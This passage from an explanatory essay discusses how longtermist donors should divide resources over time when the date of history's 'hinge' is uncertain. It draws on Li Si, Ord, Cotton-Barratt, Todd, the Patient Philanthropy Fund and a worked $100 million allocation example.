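Li Si made an asymmetry argument for destroying the feudal lords at once, calling the opportunity "one moment in 10,000 ages". Qin defeated its last rival in 221 BC, but the dynasty collapsed about fifteen years later, and separate kingdoms reappeared. By 202 BC the founder of the Han dynasty had reunited China. Qin's conquests may have made this easier, but the opportunity to unify China had recurred within twenty years.

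An example like this doesn't refute the asymmetry argument, because the argument allows for many false alarms. Suppose ten generations each have a 10 per cent credence that theirs is the hinge, and one of them is right. If they all act urgently, the nine false alarms lose 45 units in total, whereas missing the hinge by acting patiently would lose 100. But if only one in a hundred generations with similar evidence is right, acting urgently loses 495 units for every 100 it saves. Whether urgency is worthwhile therefore depends on how often such evidence has misled people, and MacAskill thinks we have a poor record of predicting which events will be historically important.

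These totals also assume that a false alarm loses only 5, which may be too low if every generation reasons the same way. Suppose each of ten generations earns 1 unit of resources, savings neither grow nor shrink, and each generation is equally likely to live at the hinge. The first generation has a 10 per cent credence that now is the hinge, and later generations have higher credences because they can rule out earlier dates. If a 10 per cent credence is enough to make a generation spend everything, they all will, and the generation at the hinge will have only its own unit. If all earlier generations had saved instead, it would have had 5.5 units on average.

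However, the benefit of saving depends on somebody recognising the hinge. If nobody can, and all ten generations save until the last one spends everything, there is a 10 per cent chance that 10 units are available at the right time. The expected amount is therefore 1 unit, the same as if every generation had spent its own. Saving also achieves little if resources rarely last. If only a twentieth of them survived each generation, even people who recognised the hinge would have at most about 1.05 units.

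So people today need evidence that Li Si couldn't have had. The clearest evidence is physical. No ruler in his time could have ended the human species, and a disastrous war in China would have left most of humanity unharmed. Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens create dangers on a different scale, whether or not people think their own time is special. The feeling that the world has never changed so fast is weak evidence, because people could have said the same in 1850 and 1950 and been right both times.

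Evidence that sets us apart from Li Si may not set us apart from people in 2126, who could face the same weapons or worse ones. A donor deciding whether to wait needs evidence that an opportunity is about to close. This might be a forecast that a technology capable of locking in values will arrive by a particular date, especially from forecasters who have a good record and gain nothing from the alarm. It might also be evidence that protective work takes twenty years and that the danger will arrive in twenty-five. Li Si also gave his ruler a deadline, but his only evidence for it was his own prediction of what the feudal lords would do.

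## How should resources be divided when the date of the hinge is uncertain?

Someone who gives the asymmetry argument some weight still has to decide how much to spend now, and on what. Even *We should act as if we live at the hinge of history*, which proposed the argument, says that urgent longtermists clearly shouldn't spend all their resources within one year. People who work on existential risk were discussing how to spread effort over time several years before MacAskill's 2019 post.

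### Which work should come first?

Toby Ord's essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) starts with a reason to wait, which he calls nearsightedness. Someone might spend a decade trying to make AI safer, then learn that the greater danger lay elsewhere or that AI developers would have done the same work anyway. People see a danger more clearly as it gets closer, so other things being equal, an hour of work on it is worth more the later it is done.

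But some kinds of work are worth more when done early. A movement heading in the wrong direction gains more by changing course sooner. Skills and influence acquired early are useful for longer. Recruitment can compound, and Ord thought an hour spent on it early could produce a hundred extra hours of work later. Some research has to happen in sequence, so hiring more people at the last minute can't replace an early start. Ord was least certain about this last point.

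He concluded that for the next decade people should mostly work on growth, training and choosing a direction, and after that do more research on specific dangers. Research on specific dangers in 2014 might have less than a tenth of the value it would have later. He made exceptions for early research that would show whether a danger was real, or would make the subject respectable enough to attract other academics.

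Ord's 2014 advice depended on when he expected the risk from AI to arrive. He thought most of it was at least 25 years away, because the median expert in a survey he cited expected roughly human-level AI by 2040. The decade he set aside for preparation ended in 2024, and he now expects AI to transform the world sooner, with a median date of 2038. The same reasoning therefore favours much more direct work today than it did in 2014.

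In the debate about the hinge, much of what Ord recommended counts as investment. A foundation that spends its whole budget on recruitment and training is acting patiently, even though it has no savings.

### Extra weight for early dangers

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives a reason to do more direct work early. Many people will be able to work on a danger that arrives in fifty years, but only people alive now can prepare for one that arrives in ten. If the danger comes early, fewer people will have worked on it, so each person's contribution matters more.

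Extra work on the problem has diminishing returns because its difficulty is so uncertain. Suppose a solution might take anything from ten to a million years of one researcher's time, and each tenfold range is equally likely. Increasing the total work from 100 years to 1,000 then adds as much to the chance of success as increasing it from 1,000 to 10,000. An extra year of work therefore adds about ten times as much to the chance of success when the total is 100 years as when it is 1,000.

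Cotton-Barratt compared work on the safety of AI that arrives within 20 years with work on AI that arrives 20 to 70 years from now. In his first model, the value of early-scenario work relative to late-scenario work is the product of three ratios: how likely the early scenario is compared with the late one, how relevant today's work would be to each, and how much more work the late problem will eventually receive. He collected estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their medians give:

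0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

They thought early AI was less than a quarter as likely as late AI, but preparing for early AI did about three times as much good.

The second model assumes that work on each problem grows exponentially because existing work attracts more. A 1 per cent boost today is then still a 1 per cent boost when the danger arrives, so the extra decades no longer make late-scenario work less valuable. The comparison depends instead on how much work people have already done on each problem. The median estimate was three times as much for late AI, which makes early-scenario work 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, times as valuable as late-scenario work. Late-scenario work is therefore about one and a half times as valuable.

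Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models and tentatively concluded that people should pay more attention to early scenarios. The ratio in the first model ranges from about 0.12, using all the lowest estimates, to about 150, using all the highest.

Both models also leave out the option of saving money until the late danger is close. Suppose, following Ord's rough guess, that research today on the late danger is worth a tenth as much as research done nearer the time. At the median ratio, today's research on the early danger would have a relevance of 0.15, and saved money would have a relevance of 1. The calculation becomes 0.22 × 0.15 × 10, or 0.33, so saving for the late danger does three times as much good as working on the early one, even if the savings never grow. Cotton-Barratt's argument therefore supports choosing early dangers when working now more strongly than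 it supports working now instead of saving.

He also noticed why people might neglect early scenarios. If someone gives early AI a 1 per cent chance and it doesn't come, that chance will probably seem in hindsight to have been zero. It is hard to ask anyone to spend twenty years on work that will very likely seem wasted afterwards.

### Has AI safety already hedged enough?

By 2026, people were asking whether AI safety specialists had gone too far the other way. Ord's essay *Broad Timelines* (2026) argues that experts disagree too much for anyone to plan around a single date. His own 80 per cent range for transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years. He compares a minister who picks a convenient date from such a range to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and acts as if it won't.

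Ord wants governments and academics to do much more to prepare for the early arrival of transformative AI, but he suspects that specialists may already be betting on it rather than hedging against it. He once thought there was no time to write another book, since a book takes about five years to have much effect. He now puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have. Direct work is also more neglected now than it will be later, which counts against the book. Overall, he guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have much effect, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for the possibility of early AI.

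A commenter on the forum version of *Broad timelines* replied that most people should still focus on early dates. They gave a 25 per cent chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years, and a 50 per cent chance within five. They also thought that work aimed at early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival is less useful if AI comes early. If so, wrongly preparing for an early date does less harm than wrongly preparing for a late one.

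The answer can also depend on the goal. For preventing an AI takeover, Forethought recommends concentrating on scenarios two to ten years away. For improving a future in which humans keep control, it tentatively recommends scenarios more than ten years away. Humans are more likely to avoid a takeover if AI arrives late, so this work is less likely to be wasted.

### Patient and urgent longtermists

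In a podcast interview, Koehler, Todd and colleagues (2020), in *Benjamin Todd on varieties of longtermism*, discussed how people's spending depends on their view of the next few decades. Todd distinguished these positions:

| Position | The next few decades | What to fund |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | No more influential than later times | Movement-building, research into priorities, savings |
| Broad urgent | Unusually influential, but nobody knows which events will matter most | Reducing general risk factors, such as conflict between great powers |
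| Targeted urgent | Unusually influential, and we know which events matter | Work on particular dangers, such as AI or engineered pandemics |

Some targeted urgent longtermists want to prevent extinction, while others want to influence something else that will last, such as the values built into advanced AI. Todd favoured work on existential risk, with patience as his second choice. He thought many longtermists would accept spending 10 per cent of their resources on broad urgent work, but that the movement was spending much less than 2 per cent on it.

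Using Trammell's model, Todd estimated that someone who thinks the next hundred years are unusually influential should spend a couple of per cent of their money a year. A patient longtermist would spend perhaps one percentage point less. Someone who thinks the next decade is unusually influential should spend about 10 per cent.

Arden Koehler, the interviewer, suggested the basic idea of the asymmetry argument five years before the forum post. Todd had said that patience might keep more options open for someone unsure which view to take. Koehler thought that person should choose urgency, because missing the moment seemed the bigger mistake. Todd agreed that an extinction we could have prevented would be "the ultimate loss of optionality", but said he was unsure whether the uncertainty favoured urgency or patience.

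Patient and urgent longtermism may not differ much in practice. In the forum version of his article on patient longtermism, Todd wrote that patient longtermists would spend much less than urgent ones on present dangers. The version on his organisation's website, 80,000 Hours' *The emerging school of patient longtermism*, instead says that the difference may not be large, because tackling present problems also helps to build a movement.

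### A fund that waits

Founders Pledge put the patient view into practice in October 2021, when it launched the Patient Philanthropy Fund with $1 million from the fund's first supporters. It describes the fund as an emergency fund for humanity. According to its *Patient Philanthropy Fund* page, the fund now has $3,249,320 invested.

A committee that includes Trammell decides when to spend the fund's money, which may be decades or centuries from now. Until an extraordinary opportunity appears, the fund invests in a global stock index and gives away less than 1 per cent a year, to keep its committee in practice. It gave $2,000 in 2023, $2,600 in 2024 and $5,393 in 2025. The 2025 grant, less than 0.2 per cent of the present balance, went to METR, which measures how fast AI capabilities are advancing. Founders Pledge pays the running costs.

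Founders Pledge explained in *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund* that the fund is supposed to become an independent charity when it reaches $100 million, or after ten years if it has at least $10 million by then. To have $10 million by October 2031, it would have to grow by about 25 per cent a year, including new gifts. With annual returns of 5 per cent and no gifts, it would have a little over $4 million.

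If Ord is right, there is about a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will arrive before the fund's tenth anniversary. The fund's strategy allows it to respond before then. But its committee would have to recognise the moment and find useful projects quickly, after years of making one tiny grant at a time. A few larger grants now would give it better practice.

### Actions that are worthwhile either way

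Some actions do good whenever the hinge comes. In *The Hinge of History* (2021, also published in the Kathmandu Post), the philosopher Peter Singer warned that treating extinction as the overriding concern can make present problems seem tiny and justify almost anything that improves humanity's odds. He recommends reducing extinction risk in ways that also help people alive today. He thinks reducing poverty and improving education are worthwhile even if now isn't the hinge, and that few actions are more likely to help if it is.

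Crummett (2022), in *Living in the Hinge of History*, thinks that some people should work directly on dangers such as AI, but that there is only so much useful work to do and many people lack the skills for it. He thinks others may do more for the distant future by building fairer societies, whose members will be better able to deal with a crisis.

Singer's claim is about how likely an action is to help, but a donor also needs to know how much it would help. Suppose a donation to education does 3 units of good no matter when the hinge comes, while the same sum spent on preventing a pandemic does 100 units if now is the hinge and none otherwise. For someone with a 10 per cent credence that now is the hinge, pandemic prevention does 10 units of good in expectation, compared with 3 for education, even though the donation to education is never wasted. The case for education is stronger for a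 broad urgent longtermist, who doesn't know which danger to prevent.

Preventing pandemics also meets Singer's condition, since people alive today want to avoid dying in one. Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley have argued that even ordinary cost–benefit analysis justifies governments spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Suppose a country of 330 million people values each life saved at $10 million, and a programme would reduce by one in 10,000 the chance of a disaster that killed everyone there. The programme would save 33,000 lives in expectation, so it would be worth up to $330 billion without counting future generations. A democratic government could defend that spending to its voters, and Shulman and Thornley think a policy based on such analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one based on longtermism.

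Roussos and colleagues conclude that present existential risks deserve urgent attention whether or not this is the most critical moment in history. They would rather study particular risks and decisions than argue about the hinge.

That is enough to justify a good deal of urgent work. But a project to prevent pandemics may be well worth its cost today and still do less good than another project in 2050. A foundation with money set aside for the long-run future has to compare the two, and the asymmetry argument still helps with this. It gives the foundation reason to ask how likely an opportunity is to disappear before savings could be used on it, and how much would be lost by spending too early or waiting too long. The foundation can ask this about a particular danger without using the word "hinge". If governments followed Shulman and Thornley's advice, they would fund many of the best present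 projects themselves, which would give private donors more reason to save.

### Dividing $100 million

Suppose a foundation has $100 million for the long-run future and thinks the hinge will come within ten years, in about 30 years or in about 200. It assumes that the three possible hinges matter equally, and that doubling the resources available at any of them adds the same amount of good. The credences and other donors' spending below are invented. The chances that savings last are based on Trammell's rough loss rate of 0.5 per cent a year and leave out losses in the first decade.

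The foundation multiplies its credence in each possible hinge date by the chance that savings last until then. It then calculates how to divide everyone's money in proportion to the results, and uses its own money where other donors' falls short of those shares. Other donors have $200 million, including what they would need to invest today to fund their later spending.

| | Within 10 years | In about 30 years | In about 200 years |
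|---|---|---|---|
| Credence | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Chance that savings last | 100% | 86% | 37% |
| Best share of all money | 17.2% | 44.5% | 38.3% |
| Best total, out of $300m | $52m | $133m | $115m |
| Other donors | $20m | $80m | $100m |
| The foundation | $32m | $53m | $15m |

The earliest hinge date has a credence of only 10 per cent but gets 32 per cent of the foundation's money. Its share of all donors' combined money rises from 10 to 17 per cent because savings for later dates may not last. Its share of the foundation's money rises further, to 32 per cent, because other donors have neglected the early date, as in Cotton-Barratt's argument.

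The foundation could spend the $32 million over the next ten years, mainly on people who can already do useful work. Ord's analysis suggests spending much of the $53 million soon as well, on training and new fields of research, since these take years to produce results and may grow faster than an investment fund. The remaining $15 million could go into a fund like the one Founders Pledge runs.

New evidence could change these amounts a great deal. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the others the same.

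| What the foundation learns | Within 10 years | In about 30 years | In about 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | $32m | $53m | $15m |
| The chance of a hinge within 10 years is 20% | $73m | $27m | $0 |
| Savings have only a 0.05% yearly chance of loss | $12m | $15m | $73m |
| Other donors are spending $120m, $50m and $30m | $0 | $47m | $53m |

Forecasters with a good record might persuade the foundation to raise its credence in an early hinge. A thorough study of old foundations, including the ones that failed, could change its estimate of how long savings last. Both questions would be hard to settle. Finding out what other donors are funding would be much easier, yet Ord says he can't tell whether AI safety specialists are hedging or betting because nobody knows the full range of their work. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, suggests analysing how much of their effort goes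 towards each possible date. In this example, such a survey could cut the foundation's spending on the early hinge from $32 million to nothing, without changing anyone's mind about when the hinge will come.
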